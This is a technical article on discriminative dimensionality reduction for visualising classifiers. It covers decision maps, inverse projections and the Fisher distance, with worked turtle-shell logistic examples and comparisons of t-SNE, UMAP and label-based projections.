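# Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction for Visualising a Classifier's Decision Structure

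## Classifiers, decision boundaries and two-dimensional pictures

Discriminative dimensionality reduction draws data with hundreds or thousands of dimensions on a flat page, using class information to choose which differences between data points to keep. It can be used to picture a classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into ships and cars. The picture shows data points as dots on a background coloured by the class the model would assign at each position. A short program can draw this picture exactly for a model with two input numbers, but no exact version exists for an image classifier, so the methods in this field use different ways to produce a useful approximation.

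### A boundary that fits on paper

A classifier, in the sense used here, takes an input and returns a probability for every class. The probabilities add up to one, and the most probable class is the model's prediction. Suppose a classifier has to tell the sex of a turtle from the length and width of its shell in millimetres, in a species whose females are larger. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers that work with probabilities, might use the formula

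$$p(\text{female}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{length} + \text{width} - 220}{10}.$$

The coefficients are invented. A shell of 130 by 100 has z = 1 and a 0.73 probability of being female, so the classifier predicts female. A shell of 115 by 90 has a probability of 0.18, so it predicts male.

The decision zone of a class is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. Here the female zone contains every shell whose length and width add up to more than 220. The decision boundary is the line where they add up to exactly 220. Both probabilities are one half on this line, and the prediction changes when an input crosses it. With more than two input numbers, the boundaries of a linear classifier are hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries of higher dimension (*Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, 2025). The boundaries of a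 neural network can curve, and one zone may then consist of several separate pieces.

A picture of the turtle classifier has length on one axis and width on the other. The classifier runs at every pixel, and the pixel is coloured by the predicted class, paler where the model is unsure. An image of 500 by 500 pixels takes 250,000 runs, which a computer can do quickly. The picture can expose faults that an accuracy figure doesn't show. *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) introduces its method with a toy example in which a small island of one colour surrounds a single data point. The model has fitted its boundary to one stray example, which is a sign of overfitting.

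### Why an image does not fit

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values for each of its 1,024 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Two standard test collections, CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes such as ships and birds) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), use this format. A grid with ten values per axis needs 100 points for the turtles but 10^3072 for these images. Even with only two values per axis, dark and bright, the image grid has about 10^925 points.

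Even unlimited computing power would not help, because no continuous mapping from a space of 3,072 dimensions to a plane is one-to-one. This problem already arises in three dimensions, where any continuous mapping from the surface of a ball to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same spot. Different inputs therefore have to share a pixel, and if the classifier puts them in different classes, no single colour for that pixel is right. A plane also cannot preserve all the distances between points. Ten dimensions have room for 11 points that are all equally far from one another, as van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) point out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, but a plane has room for only three.

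The solution is to start from a data set instead of the whole space. In this field, a projection is a mapping that gives each high-dimensional data point a position in two or three dimensions. It only has to place a few hundred or a few thousand images and can ignore the rest of the space, which consists mostly of images that look like static.

### Projections that need only distances

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular axes along which the data vary most and plots each point by its coordinates on the first two. Among all linear mappings to two dimensions, this one keeps the most variance, but that can still be a small share of the total. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs of Simple English Wikipedia, each a vector of 768 numbers, and the first two components accounted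 for 6.6% of the variance.

Two newer methods give up on preserving the overall spread and try to keep neighbours together. The older of them, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), turns distances into neighbour probabilities. For a data point $x_i$, the probability of picking $x_j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{h_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i} h_{ik}}, \qquad h_{ij} = e^{-\frac12\left(d(x_i,x_j)/\sigma_i\right)^2},$$

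where $d$ is ordinary straight-line distance. The width $\sigma_i$ is small where data are dense and large where they are sparse. The algorithm searches for the width that gives every point the same effective number of neighbours, typically between 5 and 50. It then averages the two directions, $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$, and divides by the number of points, to get one value $p_{ij}$ per pair.

The matching value $q_{ij}$ in the plane is proportional to $1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$, where $y_i$ is the position of dot $i$. The algorithm moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. Placing two close neighbours far apart increases this mismatch much more than placing two unrelated points side by side, so adjacent dots in a t-SNE picture are not always close in the data.

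UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) follows the same plan with different weights. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start by finding the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point. If $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to the closest of them, then each neighbour $x_j$ gets the weight

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

and every point outside the $k$ neighbours gets zero. The closest neighbour always has weight 1, however far away it is. The scale $\sigma_i$ takes whatever value makes the weights around $x_i$ add up to $\log_2 k$. Since $x_j$ may rank high among the neighbours of $x_i$ without the reverse being true, UMAP merges the two directions:

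$$v_{ij} = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} - v_{j|i}\,v_{i|j}.$$

For example, if the closest neighbour is at distance 2 and the scale is 1, a neighbour at distance 3 has a weight of 0.37. If the weight in the other direction is 0.5, the merged weight is 0.68.

The weight of a pair in the plane depends on the distance between its two dots,

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+a\,\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b}},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that control how tightly dots may pack. (Setting both to 1 gives the curve that t-SNE uses.) UMAP then looks for the layout with the lowest cross-entropy between the two sets of weights:

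$$C = \sum_{i\neq j}\left[\,v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}}\right].$$

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. A pair weighted 0.9 in the data and 0.1 in the plane adds 1.76 to the sum, as does a pair weighted 0.1 in the data and 0.9 in the plane.

In all these formulas, the coordinates of the data points appear only inside $d(x_i,x_j)$, so the algorithm does not need the 3,072 numbers once it has the distances. McInnes and colleagues accordingly let the user supply any measure of dissimilarity, and van der Maaten and Hinton note that SNE, the method from which t-SNE descends, can run on a table of similarities between objects that have no coordinates.

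### From a scatter plot to a coloured map

A projection produces dots on an empty background. Colouring the background as in the turtle picture requires inputs to run the classifier on, and the naive plan of sampling the input space and projecting the samples fails for the reasons above. Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer (2015), in *Using Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction to Visualize Classifiers*, sample the picture instead. Their procedure, which later methods share in outline, has four steps:

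1. Project the data set to the plane.
2. Lay a regular grid over the picture.
3. Map every grid position back to an input in the full space.
4. Run the classifier on these inputs and colour each position by the predicted class.

Step 3 needs an inverse projection, a mapping from the picture to the input space that an algorithm fits to the data points and their dots in the picture. This mapping is always approximate. The finished picture is called a decision map, and at 500 by 500 pixels it takes 250,000 runs of the classifier, as many as in the turtle example. The number of runs stays this low because the map covers very little of the input space. Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026), in *LCIP*, describe the inputs behind such a map as a single surface in the data space, so the lines in the picture show where the decision boundaries cut that surface.

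Because steps 1 and 3 both introduce errors, a map needs a check against the model. The usual one sends each data point through the projection and back and asks whether the classifier still gives the same answer. Write $P$ for the projection, $P^{-1}$ for the inverse projection and $c(x)$ for the predicted class of $x$. Round-trip agreement is the share of data points for which

$$c\left(P^{-1}(P(x_i))\right) = c(x_i).$$

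The comparison uses the model's predictions for the original and reconstructed images and ignores the true label. If the model mistakes an image of a ship for a car and also classifies the reconstructed image as a car, that counts as an agreement. The share of agreements is more informative when measured on data points not used to fit the inverse projection, because these test the map in areas between the points that were used.

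Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer illustrate the measure with three flat clusters stacked vertically in three dimensions. The middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to the other. The clusters are wider than they are tall, so PCA keeps the two wide directions and drops the vertical one, which makes all three overlap. Agreement is 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. t-SNE separates the clusters, and agreement rises to 99%. The self-organising map, which fits a bendable grid to the data, also reaches 99%, even though it wrongly splits the middle cluster in two. A high score therefore means that the colours under the dots are right, but the shapes of the clusters may still be wrong.

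### Brightness or class

In that example PCA failed because the direction that decided the class was not the direction in which the data varied most. Images have this problem on a larger scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a 32 by 32 colour image by 0.1 everywhere moves it a straight-line distance of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. Changing a 6 by 6 patch by 0.5, which could be enough to close the open side of a 3 and make it an 8, moves the image about 5.2. A projection built on this distance treats the lighting change as the larger of the two, though a good classifier would ignore it.

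An experiment on SVHN, a set of house-number images, offers evidence that this happens in practice. In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) trained a network that classified 95.3% of the images correctly, projected the raw images with t-SNE and made a decision map. Only 25.3% of the images landed in a zone of the class that the network had predicted for them, compared with about 96% for MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits. When the researchers mapped SVHN points back to images, the colours were recovered fairly well but the shapes were not, and one 2 came back as a 3. They suspect that t-SNE had grouped the images by colour. Errors in the inverse projection also lowered the 25.3%, so the figure overstates what the projection alone got wrong, but a reader of that map would still have blamed a good classifier for the fragments.

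Discriminative dimensionality reduction addresses this by replacing the distance measure. UMAP and t-SNE accept any table of distances, so they can use one in which two inputs are far apart when the model's class probabilities change along the path between them. The Fisher distance is the standard choice. Brightening an image then barely moves it in the picture if the classifier ignores brightness, but should move it noticeably if the classifier responds to brightness.

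### Many decisions or one

Most tools for explaining classifiers account for the model's decision on a single input. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence the output. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the chosen input, so, as Watkin and colleagues observe, it cannot describe the model as a whole.

A decision map shows many decisions side by side, without the reasons for them. It suits questions about how the data and decisions are arranged, and Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer list several: whether a class falls into separate groups, what the model does with outliers, where classes overlap, and whether the boundary is more complicated than the data warrant. An accuracy figure doesn't show any of these, and working them out from explanations of single decisions would take a great deal of comparing. Decision maps and single explanations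 combine well, and Schulz, Hinder and Hammer suggest using saliency maps to follow up suspicious spots in the picture.

de Bodt and colleagues class two-dimensional pictures of data as exploratory tools: they produce hypotheses, which then need a separate test. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, went through both stages with an uncoloured projection. They applied t-SNE to the internal activity of networks trained on SVHN and saw most digit classes split into two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark. No explanation of a single house number would have revealed the split. Guessing that the distinction was a burden on the networks, they removed it from the images with an edge filter and trained again. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for a plain network and by 0.65 for a convolutional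 one, which had less room to improve.

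## Distance measured by change in the class probabilities

The simplest distance based on class probabilities compares only their values at the two inputs. Two separate groups of the same class would then land on the same spot, because the classifier gives both groups the same probabilities. The Fisher distance avoids this by adding up the changes over very short steps along a path from one input to the other.

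### One short step

Write $p_c(x)$ for the probability of class $c$ at input $x$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the probabilities at another input $x'$ depart from those at $x$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right) = \sum_c p_c(x)\log\frac{p_c(x)}{p_c(x')}.$$

t-SNE minimises the same formula, with neighbour probabilities in place of class probabilities. The divergence is zero only when all the probabilities agree, but it is not a distance, because the order of the two inputs matters. Between the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) it is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other.

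Over very short steps this asymmetry disappears. Let the input move from $x$ to $x+dx$ and expand the logarithm to second order:

$$\log p_c(x+dx) \approx \log p_c(x) + g_c^\top dx + \tfrac12\, dx^\top H_c\, dx.$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient of $\log p_c$, the list of its derivatives with respect to each input number, and $H_c$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Substituting this into the divergence gives

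$$\mathrm{KL} \approx -\Big(\sum_c p_c\, g_c\Big)^{\!\top} dx \;-\; \tfrac12\, dx^\top\Big(\sum_c p_c H_c\Big)dx.$$

The first-order term vanishes. Each product $p_c g_c$ is the gradient of $p_c$ itself, and since the probabilities always add up to one, their gradients add up to zero. The second-order term simplifies for the same reason. Differentiating twice gives $p_c H_c = \nabla^2 p_c - p_c\, g_c g_c^\top$, and the $\nabla^2 p_c$ parts also add up to zero. What remains is

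$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, dx^\top J(x)\, dx, \qquad J(x) = \sum_c p_c(x)\, g_c(x)\, g_c(x)^\top.$$

$J(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix at $x$. It has a row and a column for every input number, so for a CIFAR-10 image it is 3,072 by 3,072. A program never has to write it out, because

$$dx^\top J\, dx = \sum_c p_c\,(g_c^\top dx)^2$$

needs only one gradient per class. The right-hand side is the average squared change in the log-probabilities, with each class weighted by its probability. Its square root is the Fisher length of the step.

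Some papers, including *Improved Learning of Riemannian Metrics for Exploratory Analysis* (Peltonen, Klami and Kaski, 2004), omit the factor ½ when they relate $J$ to the divergence. The error is harmless because they then compute with $J$ itself.

### Inputs, not weights

Elsewhere in machine learning, "Fisher information matrix" usually refers to a matrix computed from derivatives with respect to the model's parameters, the weights that training adjusts. That matrix describes how the predictions respond when the weights change, whereas $J$ describes how the predictions of a fixed, trained model respond when the input changes. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021) compares the two matrices.

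For the turtle classifier of the previous section, the usual matrix would be 3 by 3, because the formula has two coefficients and a constant, while $J$ is 2 by 2, because the inputs are length and width. Grementieri and Fioresi call $J$ the local data matrix, and Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, call it the data information matrix. Standard machine-learning libraries can automatically compute the derivatives needed for $J$.

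### From steps to a distance

A path from $x$ to $x'$ is a curve $P(t)$ that starts at $P(0)=x$ and ends at $P(1)=x'$. Its Fisher length is the sum of the lengths of its short steps, and the Fisher distance is the length of the shortest path:

$$d(x,x') = \min_P \int_0^1 \sqrt{P'(t)^\top J(P(t))\,P'(t)}\;dt.$$

Strictly, this is an infimum, because a shortest path may not exist. The distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but it can be zero between two different inputs.

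The shortest path is not always straight. The midpoint of the straight line between two photographs of ships is a blend of both, which a classifier might well label a car. A detour through inputs that the model always classifies as ships would then be shorter.

### The turtle classifier worked out

For a two-class logistic model the integral has an exact solution. The model is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w^\top x + b,$$

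and for the turtles $w = (0.1, 0.1)$ and $b = -22$. The gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)\,w$, and the gradient of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p\,w$. Weighting the two outer products by their probabilities gives

$$J = p\,(1-p)^2\, ww^\top + (1-p)\,p^2\, ww^\top = p(1-p)\,ww^\top.$$

A step $dx$ therefore has length $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,|w^\top dx|$. Since $w^\top dx$ is the change in $z$, and a change $dz$ alters the probability by $dp = p(1-p)\,dz$, the length is also

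$$\frac{|dp|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The integral of this expression is $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Any path between inputs with probabilities $p$ and $q$ has to pass through all the values in between, and the shortest path does so only once. The straight line qualifies, because $z$ changes steadily along it. The distance is

$$d = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt p - \arcsin\sqrt q\,\right|.$$

The shells of 130 by 100 and 115 by 90 millimetres, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.18, are 1.17 apart. Moving parallel to the decision boundary adds no distance, because the probability stays the same. For example, a shell of 140 by 90 is at distance zero from the one of 130 by 100, although their lengths and widths each differ by 10 millimetres. Length and width add up to 230 for both shells, so the model gives them the same probability.

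Moving across the boundary from a probability of 0.01 to 0.99 covers a distance of 2.74. Continuing from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.14, and the total can never exceed π. However, the same change in probability gives a larger distance near 0 or 1 than in the middle of the scale. The distance from 0.01 to 0.02 is 0.083, four times the distance from 0.50 to 0.51. This makes sense because the first change doubles the probability of the class.

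Raising the class probability from 0.01 to 0.99 takes about 92 millimetres of added length and width, and raising it to 0.999 takes another 23. Any further increase in size adds at most 0.06 to the Fisher distance, so a shell of 160 by 130 millimetres and a shell the size of a car are almost zero distance apart. The Fisher distance therefore can't identify absurd inputs if the classifier is confident about them.

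Grementieri and Fioresi saw something similar with a real network when they moved MNIST digits in directions to which the matrix assigns zero length. The images filled with noise and soon became unrecognisable to people, but the network kept classifying them with high confidence. A visualisation based on this distance alone would place these noisy images next to clean digits.

### A sphere of radius 2

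The arcsine formula has a geometric explanation that also covers more than two classes. Give each input the coordinates $s_c = 2\sqrt{p_c}$, one for each class. Their squares add up to 4, so every input lands on a sphere of radius 2, on the part where no coordinate is negative. A small change in $p_c$ moves the coordinate $s_c$ by $dp_c/\sqrt{p_c}$, and so

$$\sum_c ds_c^2 = \sum_c \frac{dp_c^2}{p_c} = \sum_c p_c\,(g_c^\top dx)^2 = dx^\top J\,dx.$$

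The Fisher length of a path through the input space is therefore the ordinary length of the curve it traces on the sphere. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) describes the matrix as the "pullback" of the Fisher metric on the set of probability distributions, meaning that a path through the inputs is given the length of the path of distributions that the network maps it to. With two classes, the available part of the sphere is a quarter of a circle of radius 2, so the upper limit is its length, π.

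The shortest route on the sphere between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is an arc of a great circle, with length

$$2\arccos\sum_c\sqrt{p_c\,q_c}.$$

Carter, Raich and Hero (2008), in *An Information Geometric Framework for Dimensionality Reduction*, give this as the natural distance there. It takes little computation and is a lower bound on the Fisher distance between the two inputs. The bound can be far too low, because there may be no path through the input space along which the class probabilities follow the arc.

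Suppose a class has two separate regions where its probability is 0.99, and the other class has a probability of 0.99 everywhere between them. The arc between the two regions has length zero because their class probabilities are equal. Any path through the input space must leave one region and enter the other, and each crossing adds 2.74, so the Fisher distance is 5.48. The limit of π holds for the logistic model, whose probability never both rises and falls along a straight line, but not for classifiers in general.

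Peltonen and colleagues demonstrated the difference on artificial data of this kind. Their points filled a square, with one class forming two clusters and the other forming the background. When they projected the points onto a line, the two clusters merged if they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence between endpoints, but stayed apart, with the background between them, if they used the path distance.

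*Applications of Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction* (Hammer, Gisbrecht and Schulz, 2013) gives another small example, with three classes of two clusters each and an overlap between classes. The Fisher distance drew the points of each well-separated cluster together, but it kept the clusters of a class apart and left the overlap visible. Mapping every point to its class label would have hidden both the separate clusters and the overlap, which a picture of a classifier needs to show.

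### Approximating the shortest path

Nobody can solve the path integral exactly for a neural network. Peltonen and colleagues describe three approximations, and the turtle formula shows how accurate they are.

The crudest uses the matrix at the starting point for the whole journey:

$$d_1(x,x')^2 = (x'-x)^\top J(x)\,(x'-x).$$

This formula is accurate only for near neighbours. The exact distance between turtles with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.999 is 1.51, but the formula gives 3.45 when it starts from the turtle at 0.5 and 0.22 when it starts from the one at 0.999. Between turtles at 0.001 and 0.999, the exact distance is 3.02, but the formula gives 0.44. Both turtles are in regions where the probabilities hardly change, so the formula leaves out the change at the boundary between them.

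A better approximation cuts the straight line into $T$ equal pieces and applies the crude formula to each. With ten pieces, the last result rises from 0.44 to 3.01. DeepView also takes short steps along a straight line, but measures each step by the Jensen-Shannon distance.

The remaining error comes from assuming that the shortest path is straight. To relax this assumption, Peltonen and colleagues treat the data points as a network, with the straight-line distances as the lengths of the connections, and search for the shortest route through any number of points. The running time then grows with the cube of the number of points, instead of the square.

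### How many dimensions remain

The Fisher distance is meant to make high-dimensional data easier to draw. In the 2015 paper behind the four-step map procedure, Schulz and colleagues argue that data measured this way are "locally approximately one dimensional" near class boundaries, because only movement at right angles to the boundary adds to the distance. They conclude that drawing these data in two dimensions is a well-defined task.

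The claim is correct for two classes, and the logistic example shows why. Under the matrix $p(1-p)\,ww^\top$, only the component of a movement along $w$ has length. A two-class neural network has a matrix of the same form, with $w$ replaced by the gradient of $z$, which can change direction from point to point. The claim also holds for the data set as a whole, though the line can branch. If one class forms three separate regions surrounded by the other, the inputs form a star with three arms, which is easy to draw in two dimensions.

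With more classes, more directions can affect the distance. $J$ is a sum of $C$ outer products, one for each class, so its rank, the number of independent directions to which it gives nonzero length, is at most $C$. The gradients also satisfy $\sum_c p_c g_c = 0$, which lowers the limit to $C-1$, as Peltonen and colleagues noted. For CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes and 3,072 input dimensions, the limit is 9.

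To see how much these directions matter, write $s_c$ for the score that a network computes for class $c$ before it turns the scores into probabilities by the softmax formula, $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. If $S$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the inputs, then

$$J = S^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)S.$$

The matrix in the middle depends only on the probabilities. Its eigenvalues give the squared Fisher length of a unit change in the scores, in directions at right angles to one another. With three classes one eigenvalue is always zero, because adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The other two behave as follows:

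| Class probabilities | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.029 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Schulz and colleagues say that only one direction remains where two classes share all the probability. A third class with a probability of 2% adds a second direction. Length is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the same change in the scores covers about a quarter as much length in the second direction as in the first. Where three classes are equally likely, both directions count the same. Ten equally likely classes would give nine equal directions, too many to show in a plane.

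Tron and Fioresi measured the rank, meaning the number of directions with nonzero length, for networks trained on the ten classes of MNIST. At 100 random inputs, the average rank was 9, the maximum, for each of three kinds of network. But random inputs are images of noise, and the rank counts even directions with very small length. The measurement shows that the rank can reach its maximum, but not that nine directions matter equally for actual digits.

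The last row of the table is typical of a well-trained classifier, whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1 at most data points. Both eigenvalues are tiny at these points because moving a short way in any direction hardly changes the probabilities, so the distance is nearly zero-dimensional rather than one-dimensional. Tron and Fioresi found that training images lie, on average, close to points where the rank drops. Grementieri and Fioresi likewise expect the rank to vary from image to image once a network's predictions for some of them are final.

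This limits how far a picture can be trusted inside a zone. t-SNE and UMAP adjust their scale to each point's neighbourhood, so they can stretch tiny differences across a visible area. Two dots at opposite ends of a cluster of ships may differ only in their ship probabilities, such as 0.9990 and 0.9995. Gaps between clusters of different classes are more reliable, because any path between those clusters must cross at least one decision boundary.

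*Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) applies the same reasoning about near-zero matrices to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool a model. It uses the Fisher information of the network's internal activity and concludes that an alteration can affect the output only through the directions with non-zero eigenvalues.

### Learning metrics

Kaski, Sinkkonen and Peltonen introduced this distance in 2001, before the deep networks to which people now apply it, in *Bankruptcy analysis with self-organizing maps in learning metrics*. Their data were companies' financial statements, and the class was whether a company went bankrupt within the next few years. They wanted a map of the statements on which distance represented a change in bankruptcy risk, so they estimated this risk and measured how it changed with small changes in the accounts. They called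 the approach learning metrics because the measure of distance is learned from data.

Peltonen and colleagues intended the distance for exploring data. They use the classes to determine the distance, then look for structure with an ordinary method that does not itself use the classes. They recommend normal supervised learning to anyone who only wants to predict an input's class.

Their 2004 paper tested the distance with Sammon's mapping, an older projection meant to preserve distances, especially small ones. They used four standard data sets: satellite images of terrain, capital letters, and two collections of speech sounds. They scored each picture by classifying every dot according to the classes of its nearest neighbours in the plane. The table gives the percentage of dots classified correctly.

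| Data set | Classes | Ordinary distance | Fisher, straight lines | Fisher, shortest routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat (terrain) | 6 | 82.69 | 87.49 | 88.95 |
| Letter (capitals) | 26 | 14.29 | 56.15 | 59.26 |
| Phoneme (speech) | 13 | 80.38 | 90.48 | 90.77 |
| TIMIT (speech) | 41 | 30.40 | 39.96 | 40.00 |

The gain is largest for the letters, where the ordinary picture was close to useless. Searching for shortest routes improved the results further for the letters and the terrain but made no significant difference for speech. The score favours the Fisher distance by design, since pictures that separate the classes score higher. But Peltonen and colleagues computed the distance from training data and scored it on other data, so the separation doesn't come only from memorising the labels.

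Another of their experiments tests more directly whether the Fisher distance ignores irrelevant variation. They shuffled the values of some input variables among the samples, which removed any connection between those variables and the classes, and then made self-organising maps with the Fisher distance and with the ordinary one. Both kinds of map got worse at about the same rate as more variables were shuffled. But with 8 of the 16 variables in the letter data shuffled, the Fisher map was still as good as an ordinary map of the intact data. Its grid also hardly spread out along the shuffled variables, so they had little influence on it.

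Peltonen, Aidos and Kaski (2009), in *Supervised Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Neighbor Retrieval*, combined the distance with NeRV, a relative of t-SNE. NeRV treats a picture as a search tool and lets the user choose whether it is worse to miss true neighbours or to show false ones. Venna, Peltonen and colleagues (2010), in *Information Retrieval Perspective to Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, compared this combination with five other projections on the same four data sets. All five also used class labels, which made this a harder test than a comparison with ordinary distance. The combination gave significantly fewer classification errors than the runner-up on the letters and TIMIT, and about as many as the best rival on the other two. Venna and colleagues measured distances along straight lines divided into ten pieces, after finding that shortest routes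 gave about equally good results.

The researchers also note that supervised pictures preserve differences between classes better "at the expense of within-class details". They did not examine a trained classifier in any of these tests. They estimated the class probabilities from labelled examples, so the results support using the distance to organise labelled data but do not show that it gives a faithful picture of a particular model.

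In his thesis, *Discriminative dimensionality reduction* (2017), Schulz describes Fisher-metric techniques as the most popular in the field and lists their restrictions. These techniques worked only for a fixed data set, with no way to add new points to a finished picture. They also needed data in the form of vectors, which rules out raw text, and discrete classes, which rules out a model that predicts a price.

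### Two methods with similar names

Carter, Raich and Hero's Fisher Information Nonparametric Embedding (FINE) also produces a scatter plot from Fisher distances, but each dot represents an entire data set. If a laboratory has measured thousands of cells from each of fifty patients, FINE estimates a probability distribution for each patient's cells, approximates the Fisher distances between the fifty distributions, and draws fifty dots. The method needs no classifier, and the derivatives in its Fisher matrix are with respect to the parameters of a distribution. The plot shows which patients have similar cells but contains no decision boundary.

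*Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis* (Herrera-Esposito and Burge, 2025) uses class labels. It describes each class by a Gaussian distribution and looks for a small number of linear features, which are weighted sums of the input numbers, that separate these distributions as much as possible. It measures the separation by the Fisher-Rao distance, which is the length of the shortest path under a Fisher metric. With ten classes, the method uses 45 distances, one for each pair of classes, whereas a projection of 1,000 images needs 499,500, one for each pair of images.

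Another difference is that Herrera-Esposito and Burge consider how inputs are distributed within each class, while the Fisher distance between inputs depends on how probable each class is for a given input. Their features can help build a classifier, but they carry no information about one that somebody else has trained. In their tests, the most accurate classification came from the features of a variant that replaces the Fisher-Rao distance with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two distributions directly instead of following a path between them.

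## True labels or the classifier's own outputs

The Fisher distance requires a probability for every class at every input. These probabilities can come from the labels of a data set or from a trained model, and the choice affects the visualisation. Suppose a classifier mistakes cars photographed in a harbour for ships. Using the true labels places these photographs apart from the ships, while using the classifier's outputs places them among the ships, because the prediction hardly changes along the path between them.

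In their 2015 paper on visualising classifiers, Schulz and colleagues made pictures with both the true labels and the classifier's own. They say that using the true labels shows where the classification is simple or complex compared with the truth, while using the classifier's labels shows which differences affect its decisions and which inputs it treats as virtually identical.

### Estimating probabilities from labels

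A label gives the class of one example, but the Fisher distance also needs probabilities at all the points between examples. The Parzen window estimate supplies them by a weighted vote, in which nearby examples count for more:

$$\hat p_c(x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,c_i=c} k_i(x)}{\sum_i k_i(x)}, \qquad k_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $c_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far an example's influence reaches.

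The result can depend heavily on the bandwidth. For example, a turtle shell's nearest labelled examples might be a female 5 millimetres away and two males 10 millimetres away. With a bandwidth of 2 millimetres, the estimated probability of female is 0.9998, because the nearest example has almost all the weight. The probability drops to 0.69 with a bandwidth of 5 millimetres and to 0.42 with a bandwidth of 10, which changes the predicted sex to male. Schulz and colleagues set the bandwidth by a standard rule of thumb.

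The estimate has a simple Fisher information matrix. Let $m_c$ be the average of the examples of class $c$, weighted by $k_i(x)$, and $m$ the weighted average of all examples. Differentiating the logarithm of the estimate gives

$$g_c = \frac{m_c - x}{\sigma^2} - \frac{m - x}{\sigma^2} = \frac{m_c-m}{\sigma^2},$$

and therefore

$$J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\sum_c \hat p_c(x)\,(m_c-m)(m_c-m)^\top.$$

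Moving in a direction adds to the distance if the classes near $x$ have different centres along it. If the males and females in a neighbourhood differ in average length but not in average width, only changes in length add to the distance there.

Peltonen and colleagues call the Parzen estimate accurate but "computationally very expensive", because every evaluation uses every example. They replaced it with a mixture of fewer components, fitted to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

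Neither version suits photographs. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, an image's two nearest labelled neighbours may be at distances of 10 and 11. With a bandwidth of 1, the nearer one gets about 36,000 times the weight of the other, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a single label. With a bandwidth of 10, even an image at distance 15 gets more than half the weight of the nearest one, so the estimate averages over much of the data set. The weights also depend on straight-line distance, so an image's brightness again affects which examples count as its neighbours. In *DeepView*, Schulz and colleagues judge such estimates infeasible for the kinds of data people use deep networks on.

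### Taking probabilities from the model

A trained classifier gives a probability for every class at any input. DeepView uses these probabilities directly, which requires no labels and no bandwidth. This also introduces no estimation error, because the model's probabilities are what the visualisation is meant to show.

However, the Fisher matrix also requires derivatives of the class probabilities, which some classifiers do not provide. A decision tree cuts the input space into boxes and gives the same probabilities throughout each box, so the derivatives are zero inside and undefined at the edges. A basic support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, gives a distance from that boundary instead of a probability. For such models, one can run the Parzen estimate on the predicted labels. The picture then follows the model's decisions, but the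 estimate blurs the model's boundaries by an amount that depends on the bandwidth.

### Projections guided by labels alone

Many other projections use class labels without involving a trained classifier. The oldest common one is linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions $w$ that maximise

$$\frac{w^\top S_B\,w}{w^\top S_W\,w}, \qquad S_B = \sum_c p_c\,(m_c-m)(m_c-m)^\top.$$

$S_B$ measures how far apart the class means are, $S_W$ measures the spread within classes, and $p_c$ is the share of examples in class $c$. Scatter plots made this way predate those made with PCA, according to de Bodt and colleagues.

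$S_B$ has the same form as the Parzen version of $J(x)$, but uses class means instead of local averages. This matters when one class forms two clusters at equal distances on either side of another class. The two class means coincide, so linear discriminant analysis has no direction along which to separate them. The Fisher distance still reflects the change of class between each cluster and the middle.

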